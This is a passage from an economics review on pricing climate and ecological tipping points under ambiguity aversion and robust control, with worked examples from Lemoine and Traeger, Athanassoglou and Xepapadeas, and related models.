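The term h · (D₁ − D₀) is the differential welfare impact, the part of the cost that arises because emissions do more or less harm after tipping than before. It would exist even if the planner could not influence the hazard. The term h′ · (V₀ − V₁) is the marginal hazard effect, the part that comes from changing the probability of tipping. It multiplies the extra hazard by the welfare lost when the system tips.

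In the example, suppose another unit of emissions costs 1 before tipping and 1.5 after it, and raises the hazard by 0.2 percentage points. The total cost is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 75, or 1.175. The differential welfare impact contributes 0.025 to this total, and the marginal hazard effect contributes 0.15.

When the hazard is fixed, only the differential welfare impact remains. It is positive when the shift makes pollution more harmful, as in de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, and negative when a whole fish stock may collapse, because D₁ is then zero. Lemoine and Traeger give a financial example in which the two terms work in opposite directions. A government that borrows more is more likely to lose its creditors' confidence, but if it expects them to write off part of its debt afterwards, the last euro borrowed costs it less in a crisis than outside one.

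Future hazards have no separate term because V₀ already includes the lotteries of all later years. D₀ therefore includes any harm that today's emissions cause by making a later crossing more likely.

### The ambiguity multiplier

With a concave *f*, the same differentiation gives

cost = (1 − h) · [f′(V₀) / f′(Veff)] · D₀ + h · [f′(V₁) / f′(Veff)] · D₁ + h′ · (V₀ − V₁) · M

where the ambiguity multiplier is

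M = [f(V₀) − f(V₁)] / [(V₀ − V₁) · f′(Veff)]

Here f′ is the slope of *f*, while h′ is still the extra hazard from one more unit of emissions. The multiplier M is the average slope of *f* between V₁ and V₀ divided by its slope at Veff. If the hazard is small, Veff is close to V₀, where *f* is relatively flat, so the average slope is larger and M is above one. If the hazard is large, Veff is close to V₁, where *f* is steep, and M is below one.

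For the square root with V₀ = 100 and V₁ = 25, M works out at (4 − 2h) / 3:

| Hazard | Veff | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100 | 1.33 |
| 5% | 95.1 | 1.30 |
| 25% | 76.6 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 56.3 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 39.1 | 0.83 |
| Near 100% | 25 | 0.67 |

The multiplier M averages exactly one over all hazards from 0 to 100%, so it cannot stay above one at every hazard. Going from certain tipping to certain safety raises welfare from 25 to 100, a gain of 75 for any planner, whatever the shape of *f*. Aversion only changes how that gain is spread over the steps in between. The averse planner cares most about removing the last few points of hazard. Removing the first few is worth less, because a slightly better chance of escape does little to reassure such a planner when tipping is almost certain.

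For small hazards and a modest loss, Lemoine and Traeger derive an approximation:

M ≈ 1 + ½ · A · (V₀ − V₁)

where A is absolute ambiguity aversion, −f″/f′. Doubling either A or the loss from tipping therefore doubles the amount by which aversion inflates the marginal hazard effect. The approximation is rough when tipping destroys three quarters of welfare, as it does in the example, where it gives 1.19 instead of 1.33.

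### Stronger aversion and repeated hazards

With the square root, the multiplier passes through one at a hazard of exactly 50%. With other functions, it does so at a different hazard, which falls as aversion increases. The next table uses the exponential function f(V) = −exp(−kV). Here *k* and the loss V₀ − V₁ affect the multiplier only through their product, which measures the strength of aversion.

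| k × (V₀ − V₁) | Hazard 1% | Hazard 10% | Hazard 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

At a hazard of 1%, as ambiguity aversion rises, the planner first values prevention much more and then values it less. A planner with an aversion strength of 100 values a small cut in the hazard no more than a neutral planner does, because the lottery already seems almost as bad as certain tipping, and reducing the hazard to 0.9% hardly improves the lottery.

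The length of the period also matters, because a hazard that is small each year can add up to a large one over a century. The multiplier is calculated for a given V₀, but aversion to ambiguity about later years lowers V₀. As a simplified example, suppose that all welfare is enjoyed at a final date, that it is 100 if the system never tips and 25 if it does, and that the planner does not discount. Suppose also that small annual hazards add up to a 50% chance of tipping. The neutral planner values this prospect at 62.5, which is 37.5 more than certain tipping. The square-root planner values it at 56.25, which is 31.25 more. This year's multiplier is 1.2, and 1.2 × 31.25 is 37.5, so the two planners value a small cut in this year's hazard equally. If the chance of tipping over the whole period is 70%, the averse planner values the cut about 13% less than the neutral planner does, although this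 year's multiplier is still above one.

Discounting weakens this offsetting effect because it reduces the influence of later hazards on V₀. The formula alone does not show which effect is stronger in a realistic climate model, so determining the sign requires the simulations.

### Aversion and the harm done after tipping

Ambiguity aversion changes the differential welfare impact by reweighting the two regimes. With the square root and a hazard of 5%, the weight on harm before tipping falls from 0.95 to 0.926, and the weight on harm after tipping rises from 0.05 to 0.0975. In the example, a unit of emissions causes harm of 1 before tipping and 1.5 after it, so the expected harm apart from the marginal hazard effect rises from 1.025 to 1.0725. The marginal hazard effect rises from 0.15 to 0.195, and the total harm rises from 1.175 to about 1.27.

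The direction is less certain than this suggests. Lemoine and Traeger use another approximation to split the change into two parts. One part scales up the neutral differential welfare impact, so it raises the cost of emissions if they do more harm after tipping. The other part always lowers the cost. They find that the second part is often larger in their climate application, so aversion reduces the carbon tax through this channel.

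That second part depends on how absolute ambiguity aversion changes with welfare, the property that decided Berger's two-period results. If absolute aversion falls as welfare rises, as it does with the square root, the two weights add up to more than one (here 1.024), and aversion raises the cost even when emissions do the same harm in both regimes. The weights add up to exactly one if absolute aversion is constant, and to less than one if it increases with welfare. The approximation treats *f* as a quadratic, for which absolute aversion always increases, so the second part is always negative.

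The function in the simulations also has increasing absolute aversion, so the negative sign is right for that function, though the approximation can greatly exaggerate the size. The chosen utility function makes welfare V negative, and absolute aversion is proportional to 1/|V|, which grows as V rises towards zero. The simulated planner therefore lacks what Berger calls ambiguity prudence. This has little effect on the carbon tax, since the current year's differential welfare impact was too small to see in Lemoine and Traeger's plot of the tax's components.

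### The climate simulations

The numerical model extends DICE, a widely used model of the world economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus. Production emits carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and warming reduces output. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, abatement and investment. Lemoine and Traeger rewrote the 2007 version of DICE so that the planner reconsiders policy every year in response to temperature shocks, which they calibrated to the temperature record from 1881 to 2010. The optimal carbon tax equals the harm done by one more tonne of emissions when the planner follows the best policy.

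Lemoine and Traeger studied two kinds of tipping point separately. In the feedback version, methane release or retreating ice sheets amplify warming, and climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) jumps from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. In the carbon-sink version, land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide, so its transfer out of the atmosphere drops by 25%, 50% or 75%. The planner knows which change to expect and how strong it will be, but not the temperature that triggers it.

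The figures in the next four paragraphs come from the 2012 draft and describe paths on which the system happens not to tip. For a neutral planner, the optimal tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide if tipping is impossible, $13.50 with the strongest feedback tipping point and $14 with the strongest carbon-sink one. The largest increase in the near-term tax is 45%, according to the draft's abstract. Peak warming falls from 3.3°C to 2.8°C with the strongest feedback tipping point and to 3.0°C with the strongest carbon-sink one.

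Lemoine and Traeger varied ambiguity aversion using a coefficient γ that runs from 2, which is neutral, to 100. It measures relative risk aversion, but only towards the uncertainty about tipping. Someone with a coefficient of 2 would give up 1% of consumption to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10%. Someone with a coefficient of 100 would give up about 9.4%.

Even this extreme planner does not behave very differently. With the middle feedback tipping point, raising γ from 2 to 100 increases the optimal tax by 6% in 2015 and by 12% in 2050. With the middle carbon-sink tipping point, the increases are 6% and 7%. Across the whole range of γ, the near-term tax changes by less than $2 per tonne and peak warming by less than 0.2°C.

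The difference between 12% and 7% arises because the multiplier grows with the loss from tipping. If the feedbacks strengthen while the air still holds little carbon dioxide, the planner can abate sharply and limit the damage. Once the stock is large, the planner has no quick remedy. The loss from stronger feedbacks therefore increases over the century, and so does the effect of aversion. The loss from weaker carbon sinks is more even over time. They are harmful even if the system tips early, because carbon can flow back out of the land and oceans whatever the planner does.

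Such a high coefficient has a modest effect partly because it applies to V, the discounted welfare of the entire future. At γ = 100, *f* is equivalent to −(−V)⁹⁹. For a small hazard, the multiplier is only about 1.05 if tipping makes V worse by 0.1%, and about 1.7 if it makes V worse by 1%. The same planner would respond far more strongly to a catastrophe that took away a large part of all future welfare.

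### What changing the prior tests

Lemoine and Traeger also varied the upper bound T̄ between 3°C and 9°C for a neutral planner. With a bound of 3°C, the 2015 tax rises to as much as $16.50. As the bound increases, the tax falls towards the level it would have without tipping. A more diffuse prior thus leads to less precaution, which may seem counterintuitive.

Widening the range increases ignorance, but it also raises the average threshold from about 1.9°C to about 4.9°C, because the upper end rises while the lower end stays at the current temperature. The chance of tipping in the first tenth of a degree of warming after 2005 falls from 4.4% to 1.2%. An ambiguity-neutral planner responds because tipping has become less likely at every step. The result shows how much the tax depends on a prior that cannot be determined from climate science, but it is not evidence about ambiguity aversion.

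### From the drafts to the published article

An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2011), had four kinds of tipping point and no separate variable for temperature. In that version, the possibility of tipping could raise the near-term cost of carbon by 50%, and weaker carbon sinks mattered least of the four. In the 2012 draft, the strongest carbon-sink tipping point has a greater effect on the near-term tax than the strongest feedback tipping point. The ranking of tipping points was therefore sensitive to the details of the model. In both versions, the possibility of tipping affects the tax much more than aversion to ambiguity about the threshold does.

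Lemoine and Traeger published their work on tipping without ambiguity in *Watch Your Step* (2014), which repeats the finding that tipping points lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. The abstract of their 2016 article describes the same two channels as the draft and concludes that ambiguity aversion raises the optimal tax "only by a small amount", without giving a percentage. That fits the draft's 6% to 12%, but the published figures may differ.

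Two later papers, each sharing an author with the article, describe it in similar terms. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, call the premium "moderate". Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, compare it with the effect of recursive utility, which separates a planner's dislike of risk from the dislike of uneven consumption over time. They suggest that recursive utility changes policy more, probably because it affects the discount rate more directly.

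### One distrusted hazard or several candidate hazards

The planner in this model has one prior over the threshold and calculates one hazard from it. A hazard of 5% has the same effect whether every expert said 5% or half said 1% and half said 9%. The spread between candidate models, which drives the results of Snow and of Alary and colleagues, does not appear in the equations. A planner who knew the hazard was 5%, but was more averse to the risk of tipping than to the risk of bad weather, would solve the same equations and set the same tax. The preference labelled ambiguity aversion therefore acts like extra risk aversion towards tipping.

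Lemoine and Traeger have a theoretical reason for this choice. They take *f* from Traeger (2011), *Subjective Risk, Confidence, and Ambiguity*, where a decision-maker attaches a degree of confidence to each probability. Traeger (2022), *Deliberate Choice under a Lack of Confidence*, develops the idea with an agency such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in mind. Experts give the agency probabilities with labels such as "careful econometric analysis" or "wild guess", and the agency applies more risk aversion to the less reliable ones. Because this adjustment depends only on the label, the agency can apply it to a single doubtful probability without a list of rival models. Traeger shows that the approach requires only small changes to the standard axioms of expected utility.

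The equations can also be read as closer to the usual smooth model. If the threshold is a fixed but unknown temperature, each possible temperature can count as a candidate model, under which the next step will either certainly tip the system or certainly not tip it. The candidate hazards are then 0% and 100%, and *h* is the weight on the models with a 100% hazard. On this reading the planner does face a spread of hazards, the widest possible. But all the uncertainty about tipping is then ambiguity and none of it is risk, so the equations still cannot represent experts who agree or disagree about the odds.

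Comparing two planners who face the models at 1% and 9% shows how much this matters. V₀ is still 100, V₁ is still 25 and *f* is still the square root. One planner applies *f* to the average hazard of 5%, as Lemoine and Traeger do. The other calculates expected welfare under each model, 99.25 and 93.25, and applies *f* to those two values. The table shows how much each would pay for a small measure, relative to what a neutral planner would pay.

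| Measure | *f* applied to one hazard of 5% | *f* applied across 1% and 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Same cut in both models | +30% | +0.02% |
| Same proportional cut in both models | +30% | +1.3% |
| Cut in the optimistic model only | +30% | −1.5% |

The first planner pays 30% more in every case, because only the change in the average hazard matters. Whether the second planner pays more or less depends on whether the measure works in the pessimistic model. The percentages in the last column are small because welfare differs by only 6 units between the two models, while tipping lowers it by 75. A more sharply curved function makes the percentages larger, as in the insurance examples.

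The single-hazard model thus cannot be used to decide what to do about a measure that is useless if the pessimists are right, a decision that matters for real thresholds. A planner using the model would spend more on any measure that lowers a small average hazard, even where one who took the experts' disagreement into account would spend less.

Learning also works differently with several experts. Suppose one believes the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to 3°C and another anywhere up to 9°C, and the planner trusts them equally at 1°C of warming. The first expert puts the hazard from the next tenth of a degree at 5%, and the second puts it at 1.25%. If the world reaches 2°C safely, their estimates for the next tenth become 10% and 1.4%. The planner now gives the second expert a weight of about 64%, but the gap between the estimates has more than doubled. A planner with a single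 hazard uses only the average, which rises from 3.1% to 4.5%. In the simulations, γ stays constant, so experience never makes the planner trust the odds more.

Jensen and Traeger treat the two kinds of uncertainty separately in a climate model without tipping points. Their planner averages over temperature shocks for each possible climate sensitivity and then applies *f* across the sensitivities.

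The two set-ups differ most when aversion is extreme. As Traeger explains, applying *f* across candidate models leads in the limit to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. With models at 1% and 9%, a maxmin planner would still pay to bring the 9% down to 8%. Applying *f* to a single hazard leads instead to a rule based only on the worst possible outcome, which is tipping. Lowering the hazard from 9% to 8% is then worth nothing, because tipping remains possible, and only a measure that eliminates the hazard has any value.

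## Robust control of pollution, and its extension to a tipping hazard

The planner in Lemoine and Traeger's simulations doubts the odds of tipping but trusts the rest of the climate model. Robust control suits a planner with broader doubts. It imagines an adversary who distorts the planner's best-guess model, subject to a penalty. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the method from control theory into economics around 2001, and Stergios Athanassoglou and Anastasios Xepapadeas later applied it to pollution. In their model, a planner who has less trust in the pollution dynamics always spends more on adaptation and usually emits less. The model has no tipping point, so extending the result to tipping means adding a hazard that the planner also distrusts.

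### The planner and the imagined adversary

Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2012), in *Pollution control with uncertain stock dynamics*, ask whether greater uncertainty about how pollution builds up justifies more aggressive prevention. An earlier presentation, Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas (2011), *When, and how, to be precautious*, sets out the equations. Emissions E bring utility of AE − E²/2 a year, where A is the level that a planner who ignored pollution would choose. They add to a stock of pollution P, and a share *m* of the stock decays each year. The stock does damage of zsP² a year, where *s* measures how harmful it is and *z* is the share of the damage that remains after adaptation. The planner's best guess is that the stock changes according to

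dP = (E − mP) dt + σ dB

where dB stands for random shocks that average zero and σ for their size. A planner who trusts this equation faces only risk.

A planner who does not trust it imagines an adversary who adds a hidden trend:

dP = (E − mP + σv) dt + σ dB

If *v* is positive, pollution builds up faster than the planner thought. The adversary incurs a penalty of θv²/2 for the distortion, where θ is the robustness parameter. A higher θ penalizes distortions more heavily and represents a planner who trusts the model more.

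The term v²/2 is the rate at which relative entropy accumulates between the two equations. With this measure, the adversary incurs only a small penalty for errors that data would hardly reveal. After T years, a constant *v* has moved the accumulated shocks by v√T standard deviations. If *v* is 0.2, the shift takes a century to reach two standard deviations, so a planner with a few decades of data has good reason to worry about it. A *v* of 2 would show up within about a year.

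The planner and the adversary then play against each other at every moment. If V(P) is welfare from now on and ρ is the discount rate, the max-min version of the Bellman equation is

ρV = max over E, min over v { AE − E²/2 − zsP² + θv²/2 + V′(P) · (E − mP + σv) + ½σ²V″(P) }

The first three terms on the right are current utility minus damage. The fourth is the adversary's penalty, which counts in the planner's favour. The last two are the expected change in welfare as the stock moves. Setting the derivatives with respect to E and *v* to zero gives

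E\* = A + V′(P)

v\* = −σV′(P) / θ

Since more pollution lowers welfare, V′ is negative. The planner therefore emits less than A, and the adversary pushes pollution up, most strongly where an extra unit lowers welfare most. Welfare is a quadratic function of the stock, α₁P² + α₂P + α₃, with α₁ and α₂ both negative, so the emissions rule is the straight line A + α₂ + 2α₁P.

Distrust affects the emissions rule only through the ratio σ²/θ. If the planner trusts the model completely, the size of the shocks does not affect emissions, because the shocks add the same expected damage whatever the planner does. Large shocks matter to a planner who distrusts the model because they make a harmful trend harder to detect.

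The planner could cap the total size of distortions instead of penalizing them. A cap may be easier to relate to scientific evidence. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas use a result by Hansen and Sargent that connects the two approaches. Under certain conditions, the best policy for a given θ is also the best policy for some cap. However, some values of θ match no cap, or more than one.

### Emissions when adaptation is fixed

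If the planner cannot change *z*, lower trust makes both α₁ and α₂ more negative, so emissions fall at every pollution level. *Pollution Control* (Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, 2011) describes this as an unambiguous case for precaution.

Suppose A is 10, the decay rate is 10%, the discount rate is 5%, σ is 1 and the damage coefficient *zs* is 0.0175. A planner who trusts the model follows the rule E = 6 − 0.1P, and pollution settles at about 30, with emissions of 3 a year. A planner with θ = 10 follows roughly E = 5.77 − 0.102P. At a stock of 30, this second planner emits 2.70, or 10% less than the first.

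At that stock, the worst case adds a hidden 0.73 units of pollution a year. The planner therefore prepares for a stock that settles at about 32.3 despite the lower emissions. If the original equation is correct, the stock settles at about 28.5, which is lower than a planner who trusted the equation would have wanted. In that case, the robust planner has cut emissions too far to guard against an error that did not exist.

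The method stops working when trust in the model is too low. Once θ drops below about 0.69 in this example, the penalty on the adversary for adding pollution is so small that no emissions rule keeps the worst-case loss finite. Control theorists call this threshold a breakdown point. Below it, the criterion cannot be used to choose between policies.

### When damage control replaces mitigation

Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas then let the planner invest in damage control once, at the start. This is self-insurance, or adaptation, and it lowers *z*. Its cost φ(z) is zero if the planner does nothing (z = 1) and grows without limit as *z* approaches zero. The planner chooses the *z* that maximises

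V(P₀, θ, z) − φ(z)

where P₀ is the initial stock. Investment in damage control always rises as trust falls. The worst case contains more pollution when θ is lower, so a technology that reduces the harm from each unit becomes more valuable.

Mitigation is subject to two opposing effects. Lower trust directly reduces emissions, as it does when *z* is fixed. It also leads the planner to buy more damage control, which makes pollution less harmful and raises emissions. The outcome depends on how strongly the chosen *z* responds to trust, measured by dz\*/dθ. Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas derive two critical values for this response:

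a = (∂α₁/∂θ) / |∂α₁/∂z|

b = a + 2α₁²σ² / [θ²(ρ + m) · |∂α₁/∂z|]

Lower trust reduces emissions at every pollution level if the response is weaker than *a*, and raises them at every level if it is stronger than *b*. Between the two values, lower trust raises emissions only when the stock is large.

The middle case arises because damage control first offsets the steeper slope of the emissions rule, which matters most at high pollution. Only a stronger response also offsets the change in the rule's intercept. In the numerical example, suppose trust falls from complete to θ = 10 and the planner uses damage control to lower the damage coefficient. If the coefficient falls by less than 2.9%, emissions are lower than before at every stock. If it falls by more than about 6.5%, emissions are higher than before at a stock of 30, and if it falls by more than about 10.4%, they are higher at every stock.

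Whether a planner would choose that much damage control depends on its cost. The 2011 presentation uses the cost function φ(z) = 1/zᵏ − 1, where a larger *k* makes damage control more expensive, and compares emissions as θ falls from 4 to 1.1.

| Cost parameter *k* | Cost of halving the damage | Effect of lower trust on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Lower at every pollution level |
| 1.8 | 2.5 | Higher when pollution is high |
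| 1.5 | 1.8 | Higher at every pollution level |

Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas call mitigation-based precaution "unambiguously irrational" in the last case. The planner still worries about pollution and spends more on protection against it, but the extra money goes to adapting to pollution instead of preventing it. This differs from the reversals in the insurance models, where ambiguity aversion could lower self-protection even when self-protection was the only option.

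The numerical cases show that a reversal can happen, but not how likely it is in practice. *Pollution Control with Uncertain Stock Dynamics*, a revised working paper (Athanassoglou and Xepapadeas, 2011), therefore applies the theory to a climate model with parameters from the economists Larry Karp and Jiangfeng Zhang. Both this version and the published article conclude that a reversal for mitigation is theoretically possible but "very unlikely".

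That reassurance applies to a system without a tipping point. Damage increases smoothly with the stock of pollution, the same share of the stock decays each year whatever its size, and a planner who emitted too much can wait for the excess to decay. The adversary can make pollution accumulate faster but cannot trigger an abrupt change. The model also treats damage control as a single purchase at a known cost, whereas societies can adapt gradually as they learn about the damage.

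### An adversary who can raise the hazard

Suppose instead that the system tips with hazard *h* per year and that welfare then falls from V₀ to V₁. The adversary can now multiply the hazard by a factor *g*. Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Social Valuation, and Climate Change Policy*, use the relative-entropy penalty for distortions of this kind:

θh · (1 − g + g · ln g)

The penalty is zero if *g* is 1 and positive otherwise. It is proportional to *h* because rare events leave little evidence about their true frequency. Doubling a hazard of 0.1% is much harder to detect than doubling a hazard of 10%.

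The adversary chooses *g* to minimise the expected change in the planner's welfare plus the penalty:

h · g · (V₁ − V₀) + θh · (1 − g + g · ln g)

The derivative with respect to *g* is h(V₁ − V₀) + θh · ln g, which is zero when

g\* = exp[(V₀ − V₁) / θ]

Substituting this back leaves −h · θ(g\* − 1). Each unit of hazard therefore costs the planner

Π = θ · (exp[(V₀ − V₁) / θ] − 1)

whereas a planner who trusted the model would count only the loss V₀ − V₁. The distortion grows exponentially with the stakes. With θ at 100, a loss of 10 raises the worst-case hazard by about 11%, and a loss of 300 makes it 20 times as high.

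As a simple stationary example, let utility be 5 a year before tipping, the discount rate 5%, the hazard 2% a year and V₁ zero. A planner who trusts the hazard has welfare of 5 / (0.05 + 0.02), or 71.4, and each unit of hazard costs the same amount. With distrust, welfare before tipping solves

0.05 · V₀ = 5 − 0.02 · θ · (exp[V₀ / θ] − 1)

At θ = 100, the solution is about 64.1. The adversary multiplies the hazard by 1.90, and the price of hazard rises to about 89.8.

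| θ | Worst-case hazard per year | Welfare before tipping | Price of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (full trust) | 2.0% | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 70.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 | 3.8% | 64.1 | 89.8 |
| 50 | 6.3% | 57.2 | 107.0 |
| 10 | 37% | 29.3 | 176.8 |

The price is easiest to interpret as a willingness to pay. The trusting planner would give up at most 0.71 of the 5 units of utility each year to cut the hazard permanently from 2% to 1%. The planner with θ = 100 would give up at most 0.90, or 26% more.

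The worst-case hazard helps show how reasonable a value of θ is, and Barnett and colleagues examine worst-case probabilities in their climate model for this reason. With θ at 10, the worst-case hazard is 37% a year, at which the system would usually tip within a few years. Such a high hazard is hard to justify if the system has already survived decades under similar conditions.

The price of hazard at θ = 100 is 1.40 times the loss of 64.1. This ratio is the ambiguity multiplier in Lemoine and Traeger's model when the function is exponential and the hazard is very small. The overall increase is only 26% because, as with repeated hazards in that model, distrust also lowers the welfare the planner stands to lose.

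### Why distrust of the hazard alone increases caution

In the stationary problem, the multiplier always outweighs the fall in the welfare at stake. Suppose the planner chooses an action *x* that determines current utility u(x) and the hazard h(x), while V₁ is fixed and nothing else changes over time. The planner's equation is then

ρV₀ = max over x { u(x) − h(x) · Π }

The argument has three steps.

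1. For any given loss, Π is higher when θ is lower. Lower trust therefore reduces V₀.
2. The right-hand side depends on trust only through Π. If V₀ has fallen, Π must have risen, even after allowing for the smaller loss.
3. When hazard is more expensive, the planner chooses an action with a lower hazard, or at least no higher one.

No degree of distrust reverses this result. In the example, the price of hazard keeps rising towards 250 as θ approaches zero. Near that limit, the planner expects to tip almost immediately but would still sacrifice a great deal for a permanently lower hazard. The planner in Lemoine and Traeger's annual model could react differently, because extreme aversion made a small cut in one year's hazard seem almost useless. That cannot happen in continuous time, because the hazard within any single moment is tiny.

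### What a reversal requires

Distrust can lower the price of hazard only if at least one of this argument's assumptions fails. In the example with θ = 100, the failure does not have to be extreme.

- **The planner can raise V₁.** Suppose distrust leads the planner to buy damage control that makes life after tipping better, as in the pollution model. If it raises V₁ from zero to more than about 17.5, the price of hazard falls below the 71.4 of a trusting planner who buys none.
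- **The planner also distrusts something else before tipping.** If the worst case includes lower utility while the system is still intact, there is less to protect. The price of hazard falls below 71.4 if the planner expects less than about 4.1 units of utility a year instead of 5.
- **Prevention cannot reduce the feared extra hazard.** The adversary multiplies the whole hazard, so a measure that halves the original 2% also halves the worst-case figure. This resembles Snow's proportional cut. If the planner simply believed in an additional background hazard of 1.8 percentage points that no policy could remove, total hazard would again be 3.8%, but the price would be only 56.8.
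- **The danger changes over time.** In the earlier example where all welfare arrives at a final date and the chance of tipping along the way is 70%, a planner with θ = 75 values a unit of hazard at the start at about 17.6, compared with 22.5 for the trusting planner.

The argument also leaves out stocks, such as pollution or fish, that carry the effects of today's choices into the future. If one more unit of pollution does harm D₀ before tipping and D₁ after it, and raises the hazard by h′, the threat of tipping adds

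h′ · θ(g\* − 1) + h · g\* · (D₁ − D₀)

to its cost. The first term is the marginal hazard effect, and the second is the differential welfare impact. For a given loss, distrust increases both in size. Both terms call for lower emissions in the pollution model of de Zeeuw and Zemel, where D₁ is larger than D₀.

The terms conflict when tipping destroys the asset that the planner is protecting. In the fishery model of Polasky and colleagues, a fixed hazard of total collapse acts like a higher discount rate, and distrust multiplies that hazard by *g*\*. If the discount rate is 3%, the hazard is 2% and *g*\* is 1.9, the planner fishes as if the discount rate were 6.8% instead of 5%.

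Barnett and colleagues found a reversal in a richer climate model, where the planner can fund research into a carbon-free technology. A discovery is a sudden change for the better, so the adversary makes it less likely. If it would raise welfare by an amount W, each unit of the discovery rate is worth

θ · (1 − exp[−W / θ])

to the planner. With W at 100, this is 63 when θ is 100 but only 10 when θ is 10. It can never exceed θ, so extreme distrust makes research look almost worthless. However, W is itself larger for a planner with more distrust, because the discovery eliminates emissions and, with them, much of the uncertainty about future warming. Barnett and colleagues report that investment in research first rises with uncertainty aversion and then falls when aversion becomes extreme.

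That climate model does contain a sudden event that becomes more likely as temperature rises. The event differs from a physical tipping point because it reveals how steeply damage will increase with further warming, and damage does not jump when it occurs. Barnett and colleagues avoid "falling off the cliff" damage partly because scientists disagree about whether tipping points exist on a global scale.

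### Fish, rivers and missing thresholds

Economists have applied robust control to natural resources since at least *Robust Control in Water Management* (Roseta-Palma and Xepapadeas, 2004), but most of their ecosystem models omit irreversible thresholds.

Vardas and Xepapadeas (2008), in *Model Uncertainty, Ambiguity and the Precautionary Principle*, study two competing species. In one exercise, the manager caps the distortion of the original model at each moment instead of penalizing it. The worst case then lowers the trend in each species' shocks by about 0.55 standard deviations per period. Vardas and Xepapadeas calculate how much the manager must change the harvest to keep the expected populations where they would be if the original model were right.

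The answer depends on whether shocks affect the two species in the same way. Both start with a removal rate of 0.5, which includes natural deaths. The table shows the changes needed in the first period.

| Correlation between the shocks | Species 1 | Species 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | −0.126 | −0.134 |
| −0.71 | −0.061 | −0.043 |
| −0.99 | −0.025 | +0.008 |

A manager who wants robustness to model errors harvests about a quarter less of both species when their shocks are positively correlated. With an almost perfect negative correlation, the manager harvests less of one species and more of the other, because a worst case for the first benefits the second, which also faces less competition.

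This exercise shows what it takes to meet a fixed safety standard, but does not determine the best harvest. Vardas and Xepapadeas derive the best harvest separately, with an adversary and a penalty, but do not calculate how far distrust changes it. In both exercises, they replace the growth equations with linear approximations around a steady state where both species survive. These approximations cannot describe what happens when a population falls too low to recover, the situation a precautionary manager would most want to understand.

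Brock and Xepapadeas (2010), in *Robust Control and Hot Spots in Dynamic Spatially Interconnected Systems*, study ecosystems in which fish or other resources move between sites. They use a transformation to split a problem with many connected sites into separate problems that standard methods can solve. They then look for "hot spots", where robust control breaks down, the system becomes unstable, or the value function stops being concave. They apply the method to a fishing model.

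A breakdown is a failure of the manager's criterion, not an ecological tipping point, and the ecosystem itself may be safe. It can occur even in the pollution model, where nothing irreversible happens, because the manager trusts the equations too little. Instability is closer to what ecologists worry about, but the linear-quadratic equations that Brock and Xepapadeas use cannot show where the system would end up afterwards.

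Other models include sudden shocks without irreversible change. In *Analytical and numerical solutions to ergodic control problems arising in environmental management*, Yoshioka, Tsujimura and Yaegashi (2020) study a river below a dam that traps sediment. Floods wash away the remaining sediment in jumps, and a manager decides when to replenish it but can act only at random times. They also compute a robust version in which the manager doubts the model of the dynamics. Running out of sediment harms the river, but the manager can always pay to bring in more.

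Azze, D'Auria and Ferrari (2026), in *Robust Ergodic Control of Jump-Diffusion Systems under Drift and Intensity Uncertainty*, let an adversary distort both the trend and the frequency of jumps in systems such as inventories and cash balances. They limit the distortion, for example to a frequency 20% above or below the estimate, and the worst case is always at one of the limits. The size of the distortion therefore does not depend on how much could be lost, whereas with an entropy penalty it grows with the loss from tipping.

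In Azze and colleagues' numerical results, doubt about how often jumps occur widens the range in which the manager leaves the system alone. They describe this as greater caution, which makes sense for a firm that pays for every adjustment and can always make another later. For a lake or fishery near a threshold, the same rule would mean waiting longer before intervening.

Making a policy robust to one kind of error can also make it more vulnerable to another. *Confronting management challenges* examines this in the Gordon-Schaefer model, a standard fishery model, where robustness means that performance changes little when a parameter is wrong. Making the harvest policy less sensitive to errors in biological parameters necessarily makes it more sensitive to errors in others, such as economic ones. A manager who guards against a mistaken growth rate may therefore lose more if the assumed price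 of fish is wrong.

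## Climate-economy simulations and the size of the effect

Lemoine and Traeger's most ambiguity-averse planner raised the carbon tax by 6% to 12%. Other economists who have put ambiguity into calibrated climate-economy models report effects ranging from a few dollars per tonne to a premium of 50%. These studies make different comparisons. Some compare an ambiguity-averse planner with a neutral one who has the same information, which isolates the effect of ambiguity aversion. Others compare an uninformed planner with an informed one, or judge policies by regret instead of expected welfare. Even when simulations isolate ambiguity aversion, its effect depends on how steeply damages rise, whether later policy can respond and which part of the model the planner distrusts.

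### Fixed policies and twenty estimates of warming

Millner, Dietz and Heal's *Ambiguity and climate policy* (published in 2013 as *Scientific ambiguity and climate policy*) collects 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, gives them equal weight and applies the smooth ambiguity model across them. The model has no tipping point.

They ran three fixed emissions paths through DICE instead of looking for the best policy. The paths were business as usual, one meant to hold carbon dioxide at 560 parts per million, and a stricter one meant to hold it at 420. They measured the benefit of each abatement path as the percentage rise in a constant level of consumption that would be as good as following that path.

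Their coefficient of ambiguity aversion, ξ, runs from 0 (neutral) to 50, and they treat 10 as representative because it roughly fits experiments with lotteries. With DICE's standard damages, raising ξ from 0 to 50 increases the benefit of the 560 path from 0.63% of consumption to 0.76%, and that of the 420 path from about 0.09% to 0.25%. The increases are almost equal in percentage points, at 0.13 and 0.16, but the benefit of the 560 path rises by only a fifth while that of the 420 path nearly triples. The proportional increase is larger for the stricter 420 path because its benefits barely exceed its costs when ξ is 0.

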